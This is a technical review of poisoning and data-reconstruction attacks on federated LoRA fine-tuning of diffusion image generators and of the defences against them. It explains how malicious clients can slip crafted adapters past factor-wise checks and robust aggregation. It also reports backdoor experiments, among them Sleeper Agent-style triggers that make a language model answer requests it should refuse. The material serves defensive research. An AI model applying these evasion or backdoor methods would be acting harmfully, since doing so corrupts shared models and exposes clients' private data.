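# Poisoning and data reconstruction attacks on federated LoRA fine-tuning of image generators, and the defences against them

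## How federated LoRA fine-tuning of an image generator works, and who can attack it

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model while keeping their data to themselves. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which merges all the clients' changes into a shared model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this practical for large models by keeping the original model fixed and having each client train only a small add-on, called an adapter. Together, they let several hospitals train one image generator to produce X-rays, or several artists train one to draw in a style, without sharing their images.

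The arrangement is open to two kinds of attack. In a poisoning attack, a dishonest client uploads an adapter that damages the shared generator or hides unwanted behaviour in it. Anyone who sees the uploads may also be able to recover the clients' private pictures from them, which is called data reconstruction. Researchers have attacked federated image generators, LoRA adapters and shared gradients in separate experiments, but no published experiment appears to attack an image generator that clients adapt with LoRA under federated training. The evidence therefore comes from similar systems, and its relevance depends heavily on how similar each one is.

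### The diffusion loss

The generators in question are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. Training begins with the reverse operation. Starting from a real picture x₀, the training program adds Gaussian noise in many small steps, and Vora, Bouacida and colleagues (2024), in *FedDM*, write one such step as

q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) = N(√(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁, βₜ I)

where βₜ sets how much noise step t adds. Since a sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, the program can jump straight to any step:

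xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

Here ε is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise and ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t. As t increases, the picture goes from nearly clean to almost entirely noise.

In each training step, the program picks a picture, draws a random t and a random ε, and forms the noisy version. A neural network predicts ε from the noisy version, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a new picture, a user starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often for about 50 steps, each time removing some of the noise it predicts.

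Stable Diffusion, an open model that Stability AI released in 2022, does all this on compressed picture codes. An encoder turns a 512 by 512 colour picture, 786,432 numbers, into a code z of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, and a decoder turns codes back into pictures. (Encoder and decoder together form a variational autoencoder, or VAE.) The denoising network, a U-Net, works on the codes and also receives the text prompt, which a separate text encoder has converted into a set of vectors c. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Mix-of-Show*, give the resulting loss, with ε̂ for the network's prediction:

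L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

The average runs over pictures, prompts, timesteps and noise. The timesteps and noise complicate data inversion, because the gradient a client computes depends on its picture and also on a timestep t and noise ε that the client drew at random and normally never sends.

### What a LoRA adapter is

Fine-tuning in the ordinary way changes every weight of the network. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction built from two thin matrices:

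W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Only A and B change during training. Training usually starts with random values in A and zeros in B (*WinFLoRA*, 2026). The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model initially produces the same outputs as the original.

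Full fine-tuning of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix trains 1,000,000 numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains only B and A, which hold 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 numbers each, so it trains 16,000 in total, or 1.6% of the original count. The saving carries over to whole models. According to *Source-Prior-Driven Selective Adaptation for Efficient Diffusion Model Finetuning* (2026), a rank-8 adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 1.6 million trained numbers, while the U-Net has roughly 860 million.

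Adapters usually sit in the attention layers of the U-Net and sometimes also in the text encoder. *Pixel Perfect MegaMed* (2025) describes this placement in SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, fine-tuned to generate chest X-rays from prompts that name a medical finding. The choice of layers affects what an adapter can learn. *Edge-Assisted Collaborative Fine-Tuning for Multi-User Personalized Artificial Intelligence Generated Content (AIGC)* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes style mostly to the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, and agreement with the prompt to the cross-attention layers, which relate the picture to the text.

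Users can also adjust an adapter after training by scaling BA up or down when generating images. *FILO* (2026) reports results at scaling factors of 0.7 and 1.0. Adapters can also be added to newer generators. *FeRA* (2025) includes LoRA as a baseline on Stable Diffusion 3.0 and FLUX.1, which use transformers instead of a U-Net. The federated systems below that name their base model use older versions of Stable Diffusion with a U-Net.

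### One federated round

Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, hosts a small example that anyone can run. *Federated Diffusion Model Training with Flower (Quickstart Example)*, contributed by aashmohd, adapts Stable Diffusion v1-5 to the Oxford Flowers pictures with two simulated clients, each holding 400 training and 80 test pictures.

At the start of each round, the server sends both clients the current A and B matrices for every adapted layer. The message contains 797,184 numbers and takes up 3.07 MB. That is half the count for a rank-8 adapter, which suggests that this adapter has rank 4. The base model is never sent, since each client already has a copy. Each client then trains on its own flower images with the diffusion loss, changing only the adapter, and uploads its new matrices.

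The server combines them by federated averaging (FedAvg), which gives each client a weight in proportion to its data. If client k has nₖ pictures out of n in total, the new shared matrices are

A = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Aₖ and B = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Bₖ

The two clients have 400 pictures each, so each gets half the weight in the average. Averaging the LoRA matrices A and B separately gives a slightly different result from averaging the products BA, and this error affects both attacks and defences. The server then sends the new average to the clients, and the next round starts.

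Five rounds took nearly ten hours. The average training loss fell from 0.268 to 0.243, while the loss on the test pictures kept fluctuating between 0.330 and 0.373. aashmohd gives a sample picture but no measure of image quality, so the example shows that the training process runs but gives little evidence of how good the generated images are.

Two features of FedAvg matter for security. It averages any matrices of the right shape, without checking how they affect the generated images. It also ordinarily relies on each client to report its own count nₖ, so a client that overstates its data gets more weight in the average unless the server has some other way to check.

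Some systems pass a single adapter from client to client instead of averaging the clients' updates. In *Federated Learning-Empowered AI-Generated Content in Wireless Networks*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this method to teach Stable Diffusion the style of traditional Chinese ink painting. Five clients, with four paintings each, took turns training a rank-8 adapter for 100 rounds. Each transfer took 9.1 MB, compared with 1,720 MB for the whole U-Net. The adapter needed about 40 rounds to produce ink-style pictures, compared with about 20 for full fine-tuning, but it reached the same training loss of 0.02 with 1.3 GB of traffic instead of 189 GB. Huang and colleagues warn that sequential training is more exposed to poisoning and leakage than parallel training, in which averaging dilutes each client's contribution.

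### Who builds such systems

Most of the work is research and demonstration. The closest match from 2025 is a proposal by Li and colleagues for phones and other small devices. They simulated three users with 100 pictures each, one with sketches, one with cartoons and one with art paintings. Each user trained a rank-16 adapter with 3.19 million parameters in the U-Net and 1.18 million in the text encoder. Plain FedAvg matched the styles poorly, so they replaced it with weights that depend on how similar the adapters are. Gu and colleagues had already run into the same problem when merging adapters for different characters. In a plain average of n adapters, each keeps only 1/n of its strength, and the characters lose their likeness.

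In *WarmFed* (2025), clients upload small Stable Diffusion adapters, and the server uses them to generate synthetic client data that gives later training a head start. The method depends on each adapter carrying a fair amount of information about its training images, which is also the information an attacker trying to steal those images would want.

aashmohd has since published two variants of the Flower example on a smaller generator, Tiny-SD. In one, *Federated Diffusion Model Training with Flower using Secure Aggregation (Quickstart Example)*, the server sees only the combined update. The other, a differentially private version of the *Quickstart Example* with a run log from February 2026, adds noise to protect individual pictures.

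Around this small core lies a larger body of work with one part missing:

- Full training without LoRA. *Federated training performs as well as centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion* (2026) covers brain scans, with hospitals as the intended clients. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *FedOT*, fine-tuned the whole U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 across five clients.
- Low-rank training of a different kind of generator. *Parameter-Efficient and Personalized Federated Training of Generative Models at the Edge* (2025) adapts a generative adversarial network, an older design that produces a picture in a single pass.
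- Federated LoRA without image generation. Poudel et al. (2026), in *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts*, trained a model that matches X-rays to text, at about 1.13 MB per client per round.

Other designs share something other than adapters. *Regime-Aware Router Learning for Multi-Domain Medical Image Generation with Diffusion Experts* (2026) distinguishes systems that exchange model updates from those that exchange synthetic images or the denoising predictions of separately trained models. In *SPIRE*, by Ozkara, Zhou and Diggavi (2026), a new client adapts a shared diffusion model by changing only a few hundred numbers. Attacks on uploaded adapters do not apply to these designs without further work.

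### Four attackers

A malicious client has the base model, receives the shared adapter every round, and sees other clients' updates only after they are averaged. It controls everything on its own side, so it can train as usual on altered images or captions (data poisoning) or tamper with the adapter matrices before uploading them (model poisoning). It may want to ruin the generator for everyone, or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt or other input contains a chosen trigger.

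An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but studies the uploads it receives. It sees each client's upload before averaging, so it can subtract the adapter it sent out to get the exact change that client made. If the client took a single step of plain gradient descent, that change is the gradient times a known constant, and the server can attempt gradient inversion, which searches for a picture that would have produced the same gradient. After many steps, the change combines the effects of many pictures and is a less precise record of them.

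Li and colleagues identify this risk and address it by splitting the server in two. One server averages the adapters without access to the full base model, and the other holds the base model and receives only a general-purpose adapter. This assumes that the two servers never collude. It also protects little when the base model is Stable Diffusion v1.5, as in their tests, because the averaging server could download a copy. Federated training alone does not guarantee privacy either. *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) points out that two earlier federated diffusion methods gave no formal guarantee beyond keeping the data local.

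A malicious server can do all of this and also alter what it sends. It might broadcast an adapter designed to make the next uploads reveal more about clients' training data, or send a different adapter to one targeted client. Clients that run whatever they receive have few ways to detect this.

The outsider has only the released model. They took no part in training and saw no updates, but they can inspect the final weights and generate as many images as they like. They may also get the model unofficially. Cheng and colleagues designed their system for the case where a client passes on or sells the shared model, and proposed giving each client a different watermark so that the leak can be traced.

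As a rule, then, poisoning comes from clients and gradient inversion from the server, because clients control what goes into the average and the server sees what went in. Several cases break the rule:

- A malicious server can poison. It has the last word on the shared adapter and needs no trick to get past the averaging.
- A client can steal data through poisoning. Someone with access to a client's training machine, but no permission to copy files off it, could train the generator to redraw private pictures on a secret trigger and collect them later from the shared model.
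- A client can stand where the server stands. In the relay of Huang and colleagues, each client receives its predecessor's adapter directly.
- With two clients of equal size, averaging hides nothing from either of them. Twice the average minus one's own upload is the other's upload. This applies to the Flower example, and to its secure-aggregation variant as well, since that too has two clients with almost equal data.

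With more clients, subtraction yields only the combined upload of all the others, unless some of them pool what they know.

### How experiments measure damage and leakage

Papers on these attacks and defences repeatedly use seven measures. Two describe a generator's output as a whole, four compare a reconstructed image with the original, and one counts successful triggers.

| Measure | What it compares | How to read it | What it misses |
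|---|---|---|---|
| FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) | Generated and real pictures, as two sets | Lower is better; 0 means identical statistics | Rare or triggered outputs; unreliable on small sets |
| CLIP score | A picture and its prompt | Higher means closer agreement | Realism, and anything the prompt does not mention |
| MSE (mean squared error) | Two pictures, pixel by pixel | Lower is closer; 0 is identical | Likeness after a small shift; tolerates blur |
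| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | The same, on a logarithmic scale in decibels | Higher is closer | The same as MSE |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Local brightness, contrast and structure | 1 is identical; near 0 is unrelated | Whether a person or object is recognisable |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Features that a trained network extracts from each picture | Lower is closer; 0 is identical | Exact details, such as lettering or a small lesion |
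| Attack success rate | Triggered outputs and the attacker's target | Higher means a stronger attack | Harm to ordinary outputs, and accidental triggering |

FID passes both sets of pictures through a standard image-recognition network, Inception, and summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of the network's features. With subscript 1 for real pictures and 2 for generated ones,

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

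where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The features have 2,048 dimensions, so a good estimate of the covariance takes many pictures. *Parameter-aware high-fidelity microstructure generation using stable diffusion* (2025) puts the usual number at 50,000 and drops FID for its own small dataset. Federated experiments often fall far short of that. Chen, Su and Li (2024), in *RELIC*, whose clients jointly learn a new word for the generator's vocabulary, computed FID on 50 pictures. Scores like these can rank methods within one experiment at best, and comparing them across papers makes little sense. Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a related measure without FID's small-sample bias, would suit such experiments better.

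CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a network named CLIP produces for the picture and the prompt. Typical values look low to a newcomer. For example, in tests by Cheng and colleagues, Stable Diffusion scored 0.316 before fine-tuning.

A generator can keep good FID and CLIP scores and still hide a backdoor, since ordinary test prompts do not contain the trigger. Cheng and colleagues found something similar with a watermark. They used an existing method to embed a 48-bit watermark in the decoder of a federated Stable Diffusion model, then swapped that decoder for a clean one. The share of images with a detectable watermark fell from 99.4% to zero, but FID barely changed, from 16.41 to 16.28.

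PSNR is MSE on a logarithmic scale. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), so an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and 0.001 gives 30. Neither measure is enough to tell whether a reconstruction breaches privacy. A blurred grey average of many faces can have a low MSE without identifying anyone, and a sharp copy of one face shifted by a few pixels can have a higher MSE even though the person is recognisable. SSIM and LPIPS match human judgement more closely, and most careful studies report several measures.

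Attack success rate needs the most care because studies differ in how they decide whether a triggered picture counts as the attacker's target. Some use a classifier, and some use a similarity threshold. A rate of 90% under a loose threshold may describe a weaker attack than 60% under a strict one.

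## What the algebra of low-rank updates implies for averaging and detection

Only the product BA changes the generator, but FedAvg averages A and B separately, and a server that screens uploads may well inspect them separately too. Both shortcuts lose information about the product, and an attacker can exploit the loss. (The constant α/r multiplies every product equally, so the formulas below leave it out.)

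### The averaging error

Suppose each matrix is a single number. One client uploads B = 1 and A = 1, with product 1, and another uploads B = 3 and A = 3, with product 9. The average of the products is 5. FedAvg instead averages the Bs and the As separately, getting 2 for each, and the product of those averages is 4.

For any number of clients, with weights pₖ that add up to 1 and bars for weighted averages, the gap is

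Σₖ pₖBₖAₖ − B̄Ā = Σₖ pₖ(Bₖ − B̄)(Aₖ − Ā)

The right-hand side is a covariance. It is zero if all clients have the same A or the same B, and it tends to grow as both matrices diverge across clients. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, point out that the gap may widen when clients train for many steps between averages or hold different data. Both conditions would apply to artists who each contribute their own style.

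Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *FLoRA*, describe the error differently. For two clients they expand the product of the averages:

B̄Ā = p₁²B₁A₁ + p₂²B₂A₂ + p₁p₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

When the server averages the clients' A and B matrices separately, the error in the combined update is the covariance between B and A across clients. Mixed terms such as B₁A₂ can be mostly signal, because if two clients have nearly equal matrices, B₁A₂ is nearly the same as B₁A₁. The claim that the mixed terms are noise, and outgrow the real update as the number of clients rises, therefore seems too pessimistic.

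In this expansion, with ten equal clients, an attacker's own product BA enters the shared model with a weight of 1%, not 10%. The attacker's B also multiplies the other clients' average A, and its A multiplies their average B, each with a weight of 9%. These mixed terms depend on matrices that the attacker did not choose. The attacker can restore the product's weight to 10% by scaling both A and B by √10, or raise it to 100% by scaling both by 10, but the mixed terms grow as well.

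Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single participant who knows the other uploads can force any weighted average to equal any vector U. The participant subtracts the others' weighted contributions from U and divides the result by its own weight. Under FedAvg, a malicious client can do this once for A and once for B to install any adapter of the permitted rank. In practice, a client sees the others' uploads only after they have been averaged, so it would have to guess the next ones. Late in training, when adapters change little from round to round, the last round's average is a good guess.

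### Four remedies and their side effects

Several groups have removed or reduced the averaging error, mainly to improve accuracy, but each remedy also changes what an attacker can do.

Sun and colleagues' FFA-LoRA gives every client the same random matrix A₀ and trains only B. The average of the products BₖA₀ is then exactly B̄A₀, uploads shrink by half, and an attacker can manipulate only B. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) shows that the rows of every update are linear combinations of the rows of A₀, so if the best adapter lies outside their span, training can never reach it. This also limits backdoors, because if A₀ discards the input feature that a trigger relies on, no choice of B can recover it. However, the attacker knows A₀ and can pick a trigger that relies on a feature A₀ preserves. The server can compare updates using the uploaded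 Bs alone, because the long random rows of A₀ are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, which makes distances between the Bs almost proportional to distances between the products.

*Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that freezing A lowers accuracy when the adapter is small. Its method, RoLoRA, trains B in odd rounds and A in even rounds. All clients share the same frozen matrix in each round, so each average is exact. The convergence proof covers a linear model with rank-1 adapters and clients that share one target. Alternating lets an attacker tamper with A again, but only every other round. A corrupted A could do lasting harm, because every honest client trains B against it in the next round. However, the server knows the frozen matrix, so it can compute how each upload would change the product BA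 before accepting it.

FLoRA, the method of Wang and colleagues, stacks the matrices instead of averaging them. The server places the Bs side by side and the weighted As on top of one another:

[B₁ B₂ … Bₙ] · [p₁A₁; p₂A₂; …; pₙAₙ] = Σₖ pₖBₖAₖ

Stacking gives an exact result and lets clients use different ranks, but the combined adapter is large: ten rank-16 adapters make one of rank 160. It also preserves the attacker's product, with weight p instead of p². The server sends the whole stack back to every client, which *LoRA-FAIR* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) criticises as a privacy risk. A malicious client can see individual uploads that would otherwise be visible only to the server.

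FLoRA clients then add the stacked product to their copy of the base model and start new adapters from scratch. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026) counts this restart as a source of error because the new adapters retain nothing from the previous shared one. If the product is poisoned, it becomes part of the frozen weights, where later adapters can offset it but not retrain it. Stacking does help if the server has already identified an attacker, because the server can drop that client's block and leave the rest as they are.

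Bian and colleagues, who tested their method on image classifiers, keep the shared adapter at its normal size. Their server computes the true average of the products, holds Ā fixed, and searches for a small correction ΔB that brings (B̄ + ΔB)Ā close to that average. The corrected adapter reproduces the average more faithfully, including any malicious product in it. But the server must already use the clients' products to compute the average, so it could easily check them then.

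All four methods still compute a weighted average, exactly or approximately, and none of them limits how far a single large upload can move it.

### Why separate checks can miss a bad product

Let e₁ and e₂ be the two unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), written as columns. Honest clients come in two groups, and an attacker borrows one matrix from each:

| Client | B | A | Nonzero entry of BA |
|---|---|---|---|
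| Honest, group 1 | e₁ | e₁ᵀ | Row 1, column 1 |
| Honest, group 2 | e₂ | e₂ᵀ | Row 2, column 2 |
| Attacker | e₁ | e₂ᵀ | Row 1, column 2 |

In an adapter, A acts on a layer's input and B maps the result to the layer's output. The first group strengthens the link from input feature 1 to output feature 1, and the second group strengthens the link from input feature 2 to output feature 2. The attacker links input feature 2 to output feature 1. In an image generator, this could make a prompt for one thing produce a picture of another.

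When the factors are checked separately, the attacker's B perfectly matches group 1 and the attacker's A perfectly matches group 2, but their product has cosine similarity 0 with every honest product.

The two honest groups also have similarity 0 with each other, so a similarity of 0 does not show that a client is malicious. The attacker stands out only because no other client sends the same update. With two clients from each group plus the attacker, each honest product has an average similarity of 0.25 with the other four, and the attacker's has 0. If the server instead concatenates each client's B and A into one vector, the average is 0.375 for honest clients and 0.5 for the attacker, which makes the attacker look like the most typical client.

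Averaging B and A separately causes errors even without an attacker. With equal groups, B̄ and Ā each contain two entries of ½, so their product has ¼ in all four positions, including the one the attacker wanted. The true average has ½ in the two honest positions and 0 elsewhere. A server that inspects only the averaged adapter cannot tell this error from sabotage. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Gradient Assembly Poisoning, an attack on language models that exploits the difference between checking the factors and checking their products.

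The factors also have no fixed scale. Doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged, so an attacker can shrink the matrix that the server checks strictly and enlarge the one it checks loosely to compensate.

Checking the product itself is cheap. The server can compare two products without ever writing them out, because the sum of their entry-by-entry products is

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = Tr[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)]

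and both brackets are only r by r. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer at rank 8, two 8 by 8 matrices replace a comparison of a million entries. Dong and colleagues accept that such checks are feasible, and say that federated LoRA systems typically avoid them to keep processing simple. After the first round the server should compare changes, meaning each new product minus the one it sent out. The subtraction leaves distances between clients as they were but alters their cosine similarities, which the shared starting point would otherwise push towards 1.

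### Robust aggregation rules

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual uploads. In the formulas below, u₁ to uₙ are the clients' updates, written as vectors, and f of the n clients are malicious. Such clients are called Byzantine, meaning that they can send anything.

**Coordinate-wise median.** For each coordinate j, the server takes the middle value:

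gⱼ = median(u₁ⱼ, …, uₙⱼ)

To compute a trimmed mean, the server discards the largest and smallest fraction β of the values for each coordinate and averages the rest. The fraction β should be at least the share of malicious clients and must be below one half.

Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). They assumed that malicious clients are a minority, that all data points come independently from one distribution, and that gradients have bounded variance and, for the median, limited skewness. Under these assumptions, if a fraction a of the clients is malicious and each client holds N data points, the attackers add an error of order a/√N. Without the skewness condition, the worst-case error of coordinate-wise rules grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical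 Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For the 797,184 numbers in the Flower example's adapter, that root is about 893.

**Krum.** Blanchard and colleagues score each update by its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keep the single update with the lowest score:

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ

The proof requires n > 2f + 2, which means at least five clients when one is an attacker. It also assumes that honest updates are independent, unbiased estimates of the same gradient, with noise that is small relative to the gradient's length. That last condition is hard to meet in diffusion training, because random timesteps and noise make gradients differ even between clients with identical pictures, and the true gradient shrinks as training converges. Larger batches help by averaging out some of the noise.

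**Multi-Krum.** The server computes the same scores and averages the m updates that score lowest.

**Geometric median.** The server looks for the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, where wₖ is client k's weight:

g = argmin over z of Σₖ wₖ‖z − uₖ‖

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) introduces RFA, which combines client updates using a geometric median. RFA tolerates malicious clients with less than half the total weight, so a malicious client that overstates its data count reduces how many other malicious clients RFA can tolerate. The server computes the median by repeated averaging, weighting each update in inverse proportion to its distance from the current estimate. *FedSECA* (2024) uses three repetitions. RFA's convergence proof assumes clients with identically distributed data and a least-squares model, which is very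 different from a diffusion model.

**Norm clipping.** The server shortens any update longer than a limit C and then averages:

uᵢ′ = uᵢ · min(1, C/‖uᵢ‖)

Clipping updates to a maximum norm C assumes that honest updates rarely exceed C and that an attack needs a larger one. Clipping doesn't limit an update's direction, so it doesn't stop an attacker from sending small malicious updates over many rounds.

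**FoolsGold.** The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds into a history Hᵢ and gives less weight to clients whose histories resemble someone else's. Before some rescaling, the weight is

vᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ), over all other clients j

The rule assumes that attackers work together towards one goal and resemble one another more than honest clients do. It does not assume a limit on the number of attackers, but it may miss a lone attacker.

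**FLTrust.** The server trains on a small clean dataset of its own to get a reference update u₀. It gives each client a trust score tᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀)), rescales every update to the length of u₀, and averages:

g = Σᵢ tᵢ(‖u₀‖/‖uᵢ‖)uᵢ / Σᵢ tᵢ

This works with any number of attackers as long as the server's data are clean and represent what honest clients hold.

An example in which each client sends a single number shows how three of these rules behave. Four honest clients send 2, 3, 4 and 7, which average 4, and a fifth client is malicious. Krum compares each value with its two nearest neighbours.

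| Attacker sends | Mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose four honest clients send 2, 3, 4 and 7, which average 4, and an attacker sends 50. The mean rises to 13.2, which makes it useless. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, then outputs the value with the lowest score. Here it outputs 3, which scores 1² + 1² = 2, while 50 scores 43² + 46² = 3,965. Krum does worst when the attacker copies the lowest honest value. The two 2s then score 0² + 1² = 1, so Krum outputs 2, half the honest average, while the mean falls only to 3.6. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) describes a real case of this weakness, in which Krum picked a lone attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds with ten clients.

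Most of these rules are easy to apply to LoRA products. Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median, clipping, FoolsGold and FLTrust need only lengths, distances and angles, which can be computed with the r-by-r formula. The median and trimmed mean need every entry of the full product, and their output may have too high a rank to fit in an adapter. For example, consider three 2-by-2 matrices of rank 1: one with 1 in every position, one with a single 1 at the top left, and one with a single 1 at the bottom right. Their coordinate-wise median is the identity matrix, which has rank 2.

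### Clients with different data

In the one-number example, the honest client that sent 7 had almost no influence on the robust results. The median would have been the same if it had sent 70. If that client is the only hospital with pictures of a rare disease, the rule has removed the information the hospital joined to contribute.

The problem is worse for the five clients in the factor example, even when the server uses products. At least three of the five values at every position are zero, so the coordinate-wise median is the zero matrix and all the clients' training is lost. Krum returns one honest group's product and loses the other's. FoolsGold does worst, because it gives weight 0 to the honest clients, whose updates are each identical to another client's, and weight 1 to the attacker, whose update is unlike any other. FLTrust rejects the attacker if the server's own pictures cover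 both groups, but if they cover only one, it rejects the other group too.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, put a number on this difficulty and gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Their coefficient κ* is the worst-case squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average, divided by the honest clients' average squared distance from that average. With ten clients, two of them malicious, their formulas guarantee a κ* of at most 7.8 for Krum and 4.4 for Multi-Krum with m = 8. An earlier bound for Krum, from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), gives 8. (Both works use a slightly different neighbour count from the original Krum.)

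No rule can achieve a κ* below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.33 in this case. The permitted error is κ* times the honest clients' spread, so it grows as those clients' updates differ more, whichever rule the server uses. This limit exists because the server cannot always distinguish a few malicious clients from a few honest ones with unusual pictures by their updates alone.

A more basic problem is that small federations can have too few clients for Krum, which needs at least five. The Flower example has two and Li and colleagues' simulation has three. With two clients, there is no honest majority if one is malicious.

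### Whether LoRA is easier to poison than full fine-tuning

Poisoned data can also do damage earlier, during a client's own training. Liang, Hu and colleagues compare LoRA with full fine-tuning when a single party trains on poisoned data (*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, ICML 2025). They conclude that LoRA resists backdoors better but suffers more from untargeted poisoning, which aims only to make the model worse.

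Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two training examples x and x′ push on a network's parameters:

K(x, x′) = ∇F(x)ᵀ∇F(x′)

Here F is the network's output and ∇ its gradient with respect to the parameters. In an infinitely wide network, this kernel stays constant throughout training, so the two methods can be compared at the start. Liang and colleagues first assume that the methods differ in only one layer, then extend the argument to all linear layers and to attention. For the layer in question they get

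K_LoRA = K_full + hᵀ(AᵀA − I)h′

where h and h′ are the layer's inputs for the two examples. B does not appear because it starts at zero.

For a layer with n inputs, AᵀA is an n × n matrix with only r nonzero eigenvalues. The usual initialization of A makes each about 1/3. (The theorem as printed assigns these eigenvalues to AᵀA − I, but the proof shows they belong to AᵀA.) With 1,000 inputs and rank 8, this part of the kernel keeps 8 directions at about a third of full strength and drops the other 992.

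This argument implies that LoRA makes a model harder to backdoor but easier to damage with untargeted poisoning. A backdoor has to change the response to triggered inputs without disturbing ordinary ones, so the attacker wants the two kinds of example to push the parameters in unrelated directions. That is harder with LoRA because fewer directions are available. Untargeted poisoning does the most harm when bad examples push along the same directions as good ones, and having few directions forces them to overlap. Liang and colleagues add that this second effect may be hard to see if the model has far more capacity than its task needs.

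The argument from the kernel to these conclusions is less rigorous than the kernel formula. It relies on two summary measures computed from eigenvalues, information bits and Rényi entropy. To compute the logarithm of a determinant, the proof sums the eigenvalues instead of their logarithms, and its entropy inequality reverses for orders above 1. Much of the support for the conclusions therefore has to come from the experiments.

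Most of the experiments use BERT-large, a language model, on six yes-or-no text classification tasks, with rank-8 adapters and five runs per setting. The team flipped random labels to test untargeted poisoning. LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, slightly on one task and clearly on others, and the gap widened as the share of flipped labels rose. To test backdoors, the team added a short string of symbols to some training texts and set their labels to 1. LoRA did up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on two tasks and about the same on another. Raising the rank made LoRA more resistant to flipped labels and less resistant to backdoors, as the theory predicts.

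The starting variance of A was predicted to affect both kinds of attack, but it made almost no difference to untargeted poisoning. In their conference slides, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real LoRA training does not strictly follow the kernel theory. Low-rank LoRA was also trained with ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA, which may account for some of the difference between them.

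The test closest to image generation used Llama-3.2-3B, a text model. The researchers poisoned 2% of its training data so that a trigger would make the model answer requests it should refuse.

| Backdoor method | Success with full fine-tuning | Success with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.91% | 84.85% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.93% | 88.89% |
| VPI | 86.87% | 84.85% |

LoRA does better in all three comparisons, but the backdoor still works more than four times out of five. All six rates are consistent with a test set of 99 prompts, in which case the gaps would be six, four and two prompts. Gaps that small are weak evidence that LoRA has a general advantage.

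It is uncertain how much of this applies to diffusion models. The restriction to r directions should carry over, because the kernel formula concerns linear layers and a U-Net's attention layers contain the same kind of matrices. The attacks are harder to translate, because a diffusion model has no yes-or-no labels to flip. The nearest equivalents are wrong captions or unsuitable pictures. A backdoor also has to steer many denoising steps towards a target picture instead of changing one answer. The researchers' evidence that fine-tuning roughly follows kernel theory also comes from language models.

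Federated training weakens the link further. B is zero only at the start of the first round, except in schemes such as FLoRA that restart the adapters, and the formula omits the term that a nonzero B adds. The theory also describes training on bad data, so any resistance that LoRA has to learning a backdoor may offer little protection against a malicious client that skips training and writes its matrices directly.

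## Experiments with malicious clients in federated image generators

No published study appears to poison the federated LoRA fine-tuning of an image generator. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) hides backdoors in adapter files for text-to-image models, but does not involve federated training. The experiments that put malicious clients into a federation of image generators all train the whole generator.

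*DataStealing* (Gan, Miao and Yang, NeurIPS 2024) is the most extensive of these experiments. It carries out the theft through poisoning described earlier, in which an attacker who cannot copy files off a client's machine trains the shared diffusion model to reproduce private images when given secret triggers, then collects the images from the released model. The paper assumes that the attacker works alone, can rewrite the local training program and knows the number of clients, and that the server is honest.

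### How the theft works

The generators are denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPMs), which work directly on pixels and take no text prompt. Users supply only the starting noise, so the attacker has to put the trigger there. Each trigger is a pattern of small patches blended into the noise at chosen positions.

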